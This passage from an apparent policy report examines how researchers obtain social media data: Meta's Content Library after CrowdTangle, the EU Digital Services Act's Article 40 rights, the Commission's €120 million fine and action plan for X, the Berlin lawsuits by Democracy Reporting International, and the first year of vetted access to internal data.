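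The deletion removes posts that people have since deleted or made private. A researcher can rerun her code, but the results will differ slightly and will count again towards her weekly limit. Meta's *Data deletion* exempts approved research on systemic risks in the EU, so the rule applies mainly to people who study other places.

Both clean rooms favour researchers who can program, which leaves out many media scholars. They also lack tools for reading posts closely and labelling them by hand. Bruns and Vodden accept that privacy concerns are valid, but argue that the platforms have exaggerated them and that harm from academics sharing data is very rare. Bruns (2026) called the design "a kind of hostile architecture" in a conference report, *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations*, but credited the library's staff with responding to many complaints as far as they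 could. NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group, judged in its *Threads* assessment that an API whose data users cannot extract falls below a minimal standard, and did not test it further.

The library can nevertheless support research that is unwelcome to Meta. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) used its API to study what happened when Meta reduced political content in people's feeds. Giglietto collected over 2.5 million posts from 901 Italian accounts, five weeks' quota for one person. He found that the average reach of posts by re-elected members of parliament fell by 72% from its peak to its lowest point, starting about ten months before the date Meta had announced for the worldwide change. CrowdTangle could not have supported this study because it counted views only for videos.

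### Meta's defence

Meta argues that the library is a better tool than CrowdTangle. Clegg said that CrowdTangle showed "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice" of Facebook because it could not measure reach. In a 2024 reply to US senators, Meta stressed that researchers can search more than 100 data fields and that the clean room guards against unauthorised use of the data. Meta also says that closing CrowdTangle freed resources for the library, and that the library meets the company's new legal duties, though the European Commission has disputed this. Meta doesn't ask to see library users' papers before publication, which gives them more freedom than its academic partners had in 2020.

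The claim about coverage is right, and Giglietto's study shows that coverage matters. The strength of the privacy claim depends on whose posts are involved. Someone with 150 followers who deletes a post has good reason to want strangers' copies deleted too, and a tool that includes such people needs tighter rules than CrowdTangle did. But privacy is a weak reason for closing CrowdTangle, which mostly followed large pages and public figures, whose posts Meta now lets researchers download. Privacy also doesn't explain why a nonprofit researcher may search the library's website and a newspaper reporter may not.

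Clegg also said that CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose" than research. This is true of its origins, but Facebook's help pages describe tools the company built for researchers. Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina told Engadget that Facebook employees had trained academics to use CrowdTangle.

### What is known about Meta's motives

The emails and interviews show that some executives disliked what journalists were finding through CrowdTangle in 2020 and 2021, and Roose reports that this dispute led to the team's break-up. Meta's documented attempt to close the tool in February 2022 came before the EU adopted the DSA that October and more than a year before the library was ready. Meta could see the law coming and was already building data tools for researchers, but neither the law nor the library is likely to be the whole reason it wanted to close CrowdTangle.

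Meta may have chosen August 2024 to keep journalists from embarrassing it before an election, but this is an inference. The timing and Meta's refusal to wait five months support it. The main evidence against it is that the Meta Content Library gives researchers the view counts that executives had declined to add to CrowdTangle. Most likely, Meta neglected CrowdTangle because the tool produced bad press, then closed it once the company could present the library as a substitute.

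Whatever its motive, Meta cut off most CrowdTangle users without rejecting an application from them. Engadget reports that tens of thousands of people had used the tool, but only "several hundred" researchers had access to the library when CrowdTangle closed. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, reports on a Coalition survey of 36 users, of whom 11 had applied to the library and four had access. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, 19 people had applied, and Meta's reviewers had accepted six and rejected one. The other 12 had received no decision they could appeal. A rule against unfair refusals would not have helped them, or the newspaper reporters who could not apply.

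## The EU right to public data: Article 40(12) and its enforcement

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some of the data that companies had previously shared voluntarily. It began to apply to the largest services in 2023, so Meta already had to give researchers publicly visible data from Facebook and Instagram when it closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. But the companies still decide who qualifies, and the first fine for obstructing researchers came more than two years after the article began to apply.

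### The law and its penalties

The DSA covers online services of all sizes and puts extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces the extra duties. Smaller services answer to national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the companies on the Commission's list are not American. The non-American companies include TikTok, the Chinese shop Temu and the German retailer Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, which many researchers had chosen as a substitute for Twitter.

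A very large service must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses, such as those to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. Companies assess themselves, and data access gives outsiders a way to check their assessments.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and hears the reply before deciding. It can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, then up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. With an annual turnover of €10 billion, a company could be fined up to €600 million, then about €1.4 million a day. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) record that the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress made such commitments in June 2025, partly on researchers' access to data.

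### What researchers can claim

Under Article 40(12), a very large service must give eligible researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is publicly accessible on its website or app, in real time where that is technically possible. To be eligible, a researcher must:

- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
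- show that the project needs the data and the time period requested, and that both are proportionate;
- use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

The article doesn't mention journalists, so it is uncertain whether a reporter at a commercial newspaper could pass the test of commercial independence.

The DSA also doesn't define "publicly accessible". Its introductory text gives examples, such as the numbers of views, shares and comments on posts by public pages and public figures. Companies have set their own definitions, and Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research tools, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). Internal data, such as records of what each user saw, falls under Article 40(4), which leaves the decision on access to a Digital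 Services Coordinator.

Companies screen applicants for public data themselves, so X decides whether a researcher studying X gets its data. A rejected researcher can complain to her national coordinator or to the Commission. But according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission doesn't rule on individual cases and uses complaints to look for systematic breaches. This may help later applicants but is unlikely to save her project.

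### How often companies approve applications

By May 2024, X had approved only 4.7% of applications, a figure that Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, found in a Commission document with most of the other numbers redacted. Newer figures from the DSA40 Collaboratory, a project at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School of Digital Studies, show that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Bruns (2026) recorded these figures at a conference in March, in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*.

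These rates are rough. The Collaboratory's tracker relies on researchers to report their own results, and people who feel badly treated may be more likely to do so. Companies now send the EU their own counts, but they can influence those counts by deciding which applications are complete. Even so, a bias towards complaints should affect the figures for both platforms, so it can't easily explain a gap this wide. The rates also leave out people who never applied. Some researchers told the Commission that they hadn't applied to X because all the colleagues they knew had failed.

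TikTok's high approval rate is a poor guide to the data researchers receive. Bekavac and Palmieri report that the audit of Instagram's feed against Meta's Content Library also compared TikTok's feed with its API, during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The API offered 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a browser. Within weeks, 17.7% to 23.3% of the posts had become inaccessible, often because they broke TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some had already drawn millions of views. Posts removed for breaking a platform's rules are among those that researchers of illegal content most need.

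### The case against X

Article 40(12) began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, a few months after the company ended free access for academics. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), for the next ten weeks researchers could either buy the commercial API or write to a general email address for questions about EU rules. X later told the Commission that people could have requested data through that address, but it had never told researchers this, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known.

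X opened an application form on 9 November 2023, four weeks after the Commission had asked how it was complying. X had received 143 applications from researchers by the end of the year, and it approved none of them before 26 January 2024. Three employees handled the applications alongside other duties. The form asked for details of an organisation's board members, shareholders and "indirect" funding, which the law doesn't require. Two researchers feared that X was using the form to map who pays for research on the platform, and X was already suing two of its critics. Most rejected applicants received a standard email that gave no specific reasons and came from an unmonitored address.

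X also narrowed the research it did allow. One successful applicant had designed a cautious project that he thought X couldn't refuse. X still asked him three times to confirm that he would study only misinformation about elections. Approved researchers got 1 million posts a month, a tenth of the old academic allowance. The hypothetical election project that needed 5 million a month would have collected a fifth of its data. A researcher who told X in March 2024 that the quota was too small apparently still had no decision in late September.

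On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. This consisted of €40 million for obstructing researchers, €45 million for selling blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, and €35 million for a faulty archive of adverts. The €40 million is small for a breach that had lasted at least 27 months. X could earn the monthly equivalent, about €1.5 million, from fewer than 40 customers on its cheapest enterprise plan. The Commission reduced the fines because the law was new. The threat of daily penalties probably matters more to X than the size of the fine.

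### How the Commission read Article 40(12)

X had rejected many projects because their use of the data was not "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. The Commission replied that the word limits what researchers do with the data, not how broad their projects can be. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who wants to compare propaganda campaigns in several countries' elections, some of them in the EU. X would have objected to her location, her interest in what users do rather than how X works, and her use of posts about other countries. She qualifies under the Commission's reading because the comparison helps to explain risks to European elections.

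The Commission also decided in the X case that researchers need not live in the EU or belong to an institution, and that a company breaks the law if it charges them without offering a free alternative. Meta's Content Library admits only researchers at universities and nonprofits, which seems to conflict with the Commission's view on institutions.

The part of the decision on scraping could have the largest effect. A company must give access to public data, and under the law's introductory text it should not prevent eligible researchers from using that data. The Commission concluded that a contract can't forbid them to scrape. It pointed out that they need scraping for work the API can't support, such as testing how the feed responds to a particular account's behaviour or checking whether the API leaves posts out. X argued that it would let researchers scrape if they asked first. The Commission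 answered that waiting for permission to copy what is already on the screen is itself an undue delay. X's terms had never explained how to ask for permission, and nobody had asked.

Only eligible researchers would be exempt, and the Commission accepts that X may use technical checks to stop everyone else, so the exemption need not open the site to indiscriminate scraping, as X warned it would. But X can't recognise an eligible researcher by her traffic. Marsh and Seiling expect that X might block a researcher who scrapes without asking, and that she would then have to prove her eligibility to get back in. She would still be better off than before, because she would not have broken the contract. However, this reading is probably the most open to challenge in court, because it relies on the introductory text, which guides judges but doesn't bind companies.

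### X's defence

X's main defence was that it lacked guidance on what the law required. The DSA instructs the Commission to write detailed rules on data access, and X argued that it had struck a prudent balance in their absence. It also worried that applicants might pass data to businesses or hostile governments. The complaint about guidance is partly fair, since "solely" and "publicly accessible" are both ambiguous, and the Commission had given researchers and companies few public answers. But the detailed rules that came in July 2025 covered only internal data under Article 40(4), and unclear wording can't explain why X took months to approve anyone or refused to read replies. The worry about misuse is weaker still, because X sold the same access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

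The Commission dropped one charge, that X cut off every approved researcher after six months, because it accepted that this was not a breach in itself.

X's challenge in the EU courts may depend on procedure as much as on Article 40. The Commission let X's outside advisers read the full case file in a locked data room for five working days, but kept X's employees out. X complained that these restrictions, which may be familiar to researchers who have used Meta's clean rooms, crippled its defence. The Commission replied that it had sent X every document cited in the preliminary findings and that the advisers never asked for more time. The legal news service MLex expected EU judges to examine the restrictions (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*). Amazon, Zalando and the porn site Stripchat have lost cases at the EU's General Court over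 their designation as very large platforms, but those cases are a weak guide to X's, which is about a fine.

### The action plan

The decision gave X 90 working days to propose remedies. X revised its first set, which was inadequate according to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026). On 16 July 2026 the Commission announced that it had approved the revised set (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to screen applications better and faster and to provide data free of charge. It also promised that its terms would no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data.

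The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the whole plan insufficient on 15 June. It found the proposed changes partly adequate but the arrangements for auditing them too weak. The Commission approved the plan anyway, after specifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. It must then submit an independent audit and follow any recommendations in it.

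The Board was right to focus on the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that auditors under the DSA have mostly checked whether procedures exist, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round. An auditor could confirm that X has a form, a fee waiver and new terms without finding out whether the API omits half of what users see. Their study suggests a better test, in which auditors scrape what users receive and compare it with what the API returns.

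The plan is also vague about quantity. X will give researchers "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has said what volumes are appropriate. The promise on scraping removes the threat of a contract claim, but X could still block researchers' software. Researchers it blocks may be no better off than Ad Observer's team would have been under the Knight Institute's draft law, which would have barred lawsuits but still let the company close the team's accounts.

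### Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the complaint is that burdensome procedures and tools leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. The Commission also made preliminary findings against Meta about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions.

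Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its reporting, appeals and data tools to comply. TikTok said loosening its safeguards could bring the DSA into conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to satisfy both.

TikTok has a point about private individuals. But Article 40(12) already requires applicants to protect personal data, and under the law's introduction, companies should anonymise it unless that would make the research impossible. The GDPR also doesn't explain much of what TikTok's API omits, such as labels on AI-generated content and signs that TikTok has reduced a post's reach, because these record the company's choices.

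Neither case on data access appears to have ended, more than a year after the Commission provisionally agreed with researchers who use Meta's and TikTok's tools. Meta's other dispute has moved faster. In early December 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on illegal content and complaints (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026). In November, it told TikTok to change its main feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

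### Suing X in Berlin

Researchers who can't wait for the Commission might go to court themselves, if the law allows it. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, has tested this twice with help from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights group.

DRI first sued X on 4 February 2025 for data on the German federal election later that month, and a Berlin court quickly ordered the company to provide it, according to Desmarais (2025). After a hearing in May, the same court lifted the order. It accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA, as Heise's *Data access for researchers* reports, but found the case not urgent enough for an emergency ruling. German judges expect people who seek such a ruling to act within a month or two, and DRI had waited too long.

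DRI was quicker the next time. On 5 November 2025 it applied to X for data on Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, and X refused on 12 December. DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the same court dismissed the case because X has its European headquarters in Ireland, and companies are normally sued where they are based. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide the data through its API, without a quota, until 30 June.

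Where researchers can sue determines whether the right is usable. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by DRI and GFF staff, explains that few research budgets could cover Irish legal costs. EU rules let the victim of a civil wrong sue where the harm occurs. The judges treated X's refusal as such a wrong because it prevented DRI from detecting risks to elections, and they placed the harm in Berlin, where DRI planned to do the research. X had asked them to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, but they decided it themselves.

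They also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without the Commission. X argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court found that organisations can qualify too, even if they have political aims. It expected that researchers would have to apply only a few weeks before they want the data, so companies can't use slow screening to delay access until it is too late.

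DRI won its order fifteen weeks after applying, whereas the Commission's case against X, opened in December 2023, will have taken just over three years if X carries out its plan on time. But the order came less than eight weeks before the vote, and by then some posts from January had probably disappeared. DRI also had specialist lawyers, which most academics don't. The ruling doesn't bind other German courts, and Peers notes that the EU courts haven't settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA. Researchers who are refused data in other member states can cite the Berlin judgment, but courts there may not follow it.

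### The charge of censorship

On 28 January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X, which they had obtained by subpoena. They called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision" and followed it with a 160-page report and a hearing. Nearly eight weeks after the fine, the Commission had not yet published the text. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that the Commission generally keeps the evidence from its investigations private. However, the DSA required it to publish a version of the decision once it had dealt with confidential material, and it later did (MLex, *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*).

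The censorship charge is a weak objection to Article 40(12). The Commission fined X over checkmarks, adverts and data access, and did not order it to delete anything. The committee's report described the data as coveted internal information, but paying customers could already buy it. Researchers can also use Article 40(12) to look for censorship, because the DSA counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk. Someone who suspects a platform of burying lawful conservative posts has the same right to data as someone who studies Russian propaganda.

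The objection is stronger against the rest of the DSA. Very large services must reduce negative effects on "civic discourse", a vague phrase, and a company that fears a fine might remove lawful posts to be safe. Researchers' findings could become evidence against the company, so people who think regulators should not have this power have some reason to distrust the research too. But withholding public data wouldn't take the power away, and it would make it harder for these critics to show that platforms were removing too much.

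The political dispute has already affected researchers. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the committee left the names of European disinformation researchers, some associated with DRI, in its documents, and that the US has imposed sanctions on several people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. Article 40(12) gives researchers a claim against X but does not protect them from a foreign government.

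## The EU procedure for internal data: Article 40(4) and its first year

Article 40(4) covers the internal data that Article 40(12) leaves out. A national Digital Services Coordinator, not the company, vets the applicants and then orders the company to share the data with them. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after this system opened, the coordinators had not approved anyone.

*Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 requests that researchers sent across all EU member states in 2024, before the Commission had adopted detailed rules. The researchers got no meaningful data, and the national authorities repeatedly delayed the process. One authority refused to consider requests in a foreign language. The Commission adopted the rules in July 2025 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, and they took effect on 29 October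 2025. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) called them the last missing piece and noted that they came out shortly before a deadline in the EU's trade talks with the United States, where many of the companies are based.

### What a researcher can ask for

The company must first write and publish a data catalogue that describes the internal data researchers can request and suggests terms for sharing each kind. Researchers may also ask for data the catalogue leaves out.

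The examples of data in the delegated act go well beyond what any API offered. They include the posts each person saw, users' connections, the data behind recommendations, the prices of targeted adverts and archives of moderated content. They also include the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares how users behave when given different versions of a feature. A researcher who wants to know whether a feed spreads false news could find out who saw each story. If the company had tested another way of ordering the feed on some of its users, she could ask for those results too. She couldn't make it run a new experiment, because Article 40(4) covers only data the company already has.

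The catalogues have not helped researchers much so far. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and superficial in a keynote reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*. Researchers therefore have to guess what a company stores, as Meta's academic partners did in 2020.

Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests with no clear research aim, while researchers fear that demands for precision will keep them from finding risks nobody has anticipated. Fuller data catalogues would ease both fears. Only the companies can write them, so their complaint about vague requests is weak while the catalogues remain this thin.

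### The application and the two regulators

Researchers apply separately for each platform through the Commission's online portal. *Article 40 DSA* (2025), an FAQ by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Five closely match those for public data: independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a proportionate request and research on systemic risks, which for internal data includes what the company does to reduce them. The other two are that each researcher must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

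Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists and freelancers, though they can still apply for public data. Civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research as part of a public interest mission. According to Weller, applicants don't have to be based in the EU.

Applicants must also justify requesting internal data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, tells them in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. Under the delegated act, a researcher can argue that the public data is unreliable or in an unusable format. The audits that compared Meta's and TikTok's research APIs with what users' browsers receive provide this kind of evidence.

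A researcher can apply to the coordinator in her own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the company's country always decides, even if she applies through her own, which only gives an opinion. Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases. It has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, and may take longer if it gives reasons. The company has no say in whether an applicant qualifies.

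### From the reasoned request to the data

An applicant who passes becomes a vetted researcher for that one project. The coordinator then sends the company a reasoned request, the formal demand for the data, and publishes a summary on the portal. The request sets the start and end dates and the method of access, such as file transfer or an API. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a clean room, whose operator must document that researchers will have enough computing power. The company and the researcher can both suggest terms, but the coordinator sets them.

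Irish law then requires the company to provide access. The relevant section, which Ireland added in 2024 to apply the DSA, is in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on only two grounds. It can object that it doesn't have access to the data, for instance because they don't exist or are encrypted, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The DSA also requires the company to propose an alternative, such as a different means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

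A company that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands. The company can also go to court, as X has already done over the Irish regulator's handling of user complaints. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026) reports that X argued, unsuccessfully, that the regulator was exceeding its powers. That case wasn't about data access, but a company could try a similar argument against a reasoned request.

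The company must tell the coordinator within three working days of delivering the data. It must also give researchers the documents they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It may not stop them from using standard analysis software, or make them delete data, unless the reasoned request allows this. Meta would therefore need the coordinator's agreement to require monthly deletions like those in its own clean room.

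The researchers must publish their findings, but they can't share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including peer reviewers, which makes errors harder to catch. Another team could use the summary on the portal to request the same data, but it would have to go through the whole procedure itself. Researchers must also apply again to add a team member, get more time, or use the data for a second project. A doctoral student who joins halfway through could wait four months to see the data.

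Meta had a right to read papers before publication in the 2020 partnership. The delegated act gives companies no such right, but the coordinator can include a confidentiality agreement in the terms of access, so companies may still gain some influence over what researchers publish.

The coordinator can also end access early. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, warns that researchers face continuing monitoring and could lose access at any time. Under the DSA, the coordinator must find that researchers no longer meet the conditions, and must hear them before it acts. A company can report its suspicions, but the coordinator decides. Edelson's team at New York University had no such protection from Facebook.

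If a company doesn't comply with a request, the Commission is ultimately responsible for enforcement. A researcher with an approved application could therefore still have to wait for a Commission case, and the case against X took two years to produce a fine.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions on access but are not an automatic reason to refuse it. Otherwise, platforms could easily use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse, since almost everything they record about their users has some commercial value. When a platform claims that sharing data would do harm, the coordinator must consider whether the platform has backed up the claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the terms of access already prevent it.

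If a researcher requests the results of tests on a new ranking system and the company objects that a competitor could learn from them, the coordinator could move the data into a clean room and still let her study them. A regulator would also settle disputes like the one in Meta's 2020 partnership over publishing minutes of use, though it might reach the same compromise. Nobody knows yet how strict the Irish regulator will be about claims that data could help competitors, because no company has had to make one.

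The GDPR requires both the company and the researcher to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. The company's basis is simple because, under the delegated act, a reasoned request creates a legal obligation to share the data, which the GDPR recognises as a basis. This also covers sensitive data such as political opinions. TikTok's concern that the DSA could force it to break the GDPR is therefore much weaker for internal data than for the public data it was discussing.

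The researcher must establish her own legal basis for processing the data, usually a public task or a legitimate interest. She needs a further justification for sensitive data, and a study of who watched which candidate's videos would almost certainly include some. She should also assess the risks to the people in the data, which the GDPR requires when those risks are high. The coordinator may consult the data protection authorities, but they can still reach their own view of whether the research complies. A university could therefore win the coordinator's approval and later face questions from a data protection authority, which helps explain why its lawyers would be careful.

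Applicants had hoped for guidance on this from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities. On 17 September 2026 the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines cover illegal content, advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors, and call on DSA and data protection regulators to consult each other, but they don't cover researchers' access to data. The EDPB (2026) acknowledged in its report on the consultation that respondents had noticed the gap, and promised to address Article 40 separately.

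Until then, the nearest guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April that covers research in general. Researchers have had to write detailed data protection plans for a new kind of access without knowing what data protection authorities will expect.

### The rejected TikTok request

The best public account of an application is Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed*, which describes their team's unsuccessful request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, suspected that hidden payments to influencers and political live streams had unfairly boosted some candidates. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, which made it easier to argue that the subject was a systemic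 risk.

The team asked for some public posts that TikTok's API failed to deliver reliably, such as all the posts with a given hashtag. It also asked for data that only TikTok had, including posts that users had reported, records of videos reshared outside the platform, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The team filed its application with the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The answer came from Coimisiún na Meán on 19 February 2026, roughly 80 working days later. The application had failed on five of the seven conditions:

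- The team had not proved that its members belonged to a research organisation.
- It had not explained its independence from commercial interests in enough detail.
- Its proof that it could keep the data secure and confidential was insufficient.
- It had not adequately justified the data and the time period.
- It had not made clear what it could publish without endangering personal data.

The first failure was over language. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they had sent documents that were not in English or Irish, the only official languages of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team had assumed that Dutch law would govern an application made in the Netherlands, then learned that the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and that Irish law governed the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi call the language mistake their own oversight. That is generous to the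 regulator, which could have solved the problem with one phone call or email. Irish law lets it demand more information at any point before it decides.

The objection about independence is more puzzling, because the delegated act gives a signed declaration as an example of adequate proof. Either the team's wording fell short or the Irish regulator wants more than a declaration. The regulator does hold that applicants must show they have no commercial interests, so disclosing one isn't enough.

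The other three failures look more substantial, because they concern what the team would do with sensitive data. Goanta and Iamnitchi had followed their usual practice for grant applications, which had worked before. They concluded that an Article 40(4) application is a different kind of document. It leads to a legal order that a company can challenge in court, so the regulator needs evidence that would withstand a challenge. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities working together may also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leak.

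The team apparently met the other two conditions, on funding and on the purpose of the research, since neither is on the list of failures. The Irish regulator appears to have accepted that the subject was a systemic risk. It seems less inclined than X to reject projects as too broad, though one case is weak evidence.

The team also applied before most of the guidance existed. The Irish regulator's answers to common questions date from December 2025. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its full guidance on 20 February, the day after the rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they were partly testing the system and think they applied too early. But if researchers had waited for better guidance, the regulators would have had no applications to learn from.

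### Applications and approvals in the first year

By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most asked for social media data, and the main subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, said nobody had received data yet but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In June Matheson noted that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a reasoned request. On 16 September Weller said that no application had been approved.

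This last report is a blogger's record of a talk, not an official count. But Weller is well placed to know because GESIS advises applicants, and an approved request should also appear on the public portal.

Researchers had wanted this right for years, but they filed fewer than two applications a week. Such a small number makes the lack of approvals harder to excuse. The 80 working days for the last of those 49 applications ran out around the time of Weller's talk, so by then nearly all the applicants should have had a decision or a notice of delay. The coordinators can extend the deadline for good reason, so the lack of approvals doesn't prove they broke the rules. Weller said they go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. That is better than rejecting people over the language of a document, but it takes time.

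The lack of approvals also means that companies have not had to respond to a reasoned request. The first year therefore shows how regulators treat researchers, but the most important part of the system, how companies respond to regulators, remains untested.

### How long a disputed request could take

The procedure is slow even if everyone meets the deadlines. The table adds up the time limits for a request that the company disputes at every stage short of court.

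| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for a change | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the change | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

This comes to about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, not counting any extension, court case or time to deliver the data. The first stage takes longer than the fifteen weeks Democracy Reporting International needed to win its court order against X for public data. Article 40(4) is almost useless for watching an election as it happens. It suits research on past events better, provided the company still has the data. A post that TikTok removed during a campaign might survive in an archive of moderated content, but a researcher would have to ask TikTok to find out.

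The time limits protect researchers from the open-ended delays that X's applicants faced. The company must object quickly, and mediation has a deadline. Regulators control the first stage, which is the longest.

### The work and the cost

Applying takes far more work than most researchers are used to. Weller listed a data management plan, a data protection assessment and compliance with international security standards, all required before the researcher sees any data. Each platform requires a separate application, so a team comparing how a rumour spread on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube must make three.

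Goanta and Iamnitchi defend much of this, pointing out that the data could reveal some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. As citizens, they would be disappointed if it were shared without strict safeguards. They are right about individual viewing histories, but the argument is much weaker for a company's enforcement guidelines or the total number of posts it removed, which needn't identify anyone. The delegated act already asks coordinators to match the terms of access to the sensitivity of the data. Coordinators could also ask for less evidence when the data is less sensitive.

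Nobody has funded this work. The delegated act requires applicants to disclose their funding but offers them none, and the only cost it assigns to the company is mediation. It is unclear who would pay if a coordinator required a third-party clean room. Researchers who use the Michigan clean room already pay for access to Meta's public data. Universities with their own lawyers and security staff will probably receive most of the early approvals.

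### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this benefits companies, which can treat data as ready-made tables of anonymous totals. Such tables suit some computational research but leave out much of what scholars in the humanities and qualitative social sciences study. An ethnographer, for example, might want the notes moderators wrote about a difficult post, which a table of removals by category would not include.

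The Irish regulator tells applicants that they may request any type of data if they meet the conditions, and that the companies' catalogues don't limit what they can request. The Weizenbaum Institute counts internal documentation as data that researchers can request under Article 40(4). The delegated act mentions data on moderation systems and processes, which could easily include written guidelines.

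The TikTok team asked for internal guidelines, so its request could have tested whether such documents count as data. It failed for other reasons, and the question is still open. A definition of data might have helped the team, but it could also have tied the law to the kinds of records that platforms kept in 2025. The broad list of examples seems the better choice, as long as the first decisions follow it. If the Irish regulator accepts a company's claim that a document isn't data, later applicants will find it hard to get similar documents.

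### Dependence on the Irish regulator

Access to internal data now depends heavily on one national authority, Coimisiún na Meán. In 2025 it surveyed 116 researchers about their plans and the obstacles they faced (Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025)). It expected many applications and asked EU researchers to apply first in their own country, so that other coordinators could share the work. In January 2026, when the first applications had been waiting for more than two months, the regulator was still recruiting an assistant director for vetted researchers (job advert from Coimisiún na Meán (2025), closing date 13 January).

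A rejected researcher would probably have to challenge the decision in Ireland, since Goanta and Iamnitchi found that the procedure falls entirely under Irish law. The argument that let Democracy Reporting International sue X in Berlin doesn't obviously work against a regulator in Dublin, so the researcher would face the Irish legal costs that the organization avoided.

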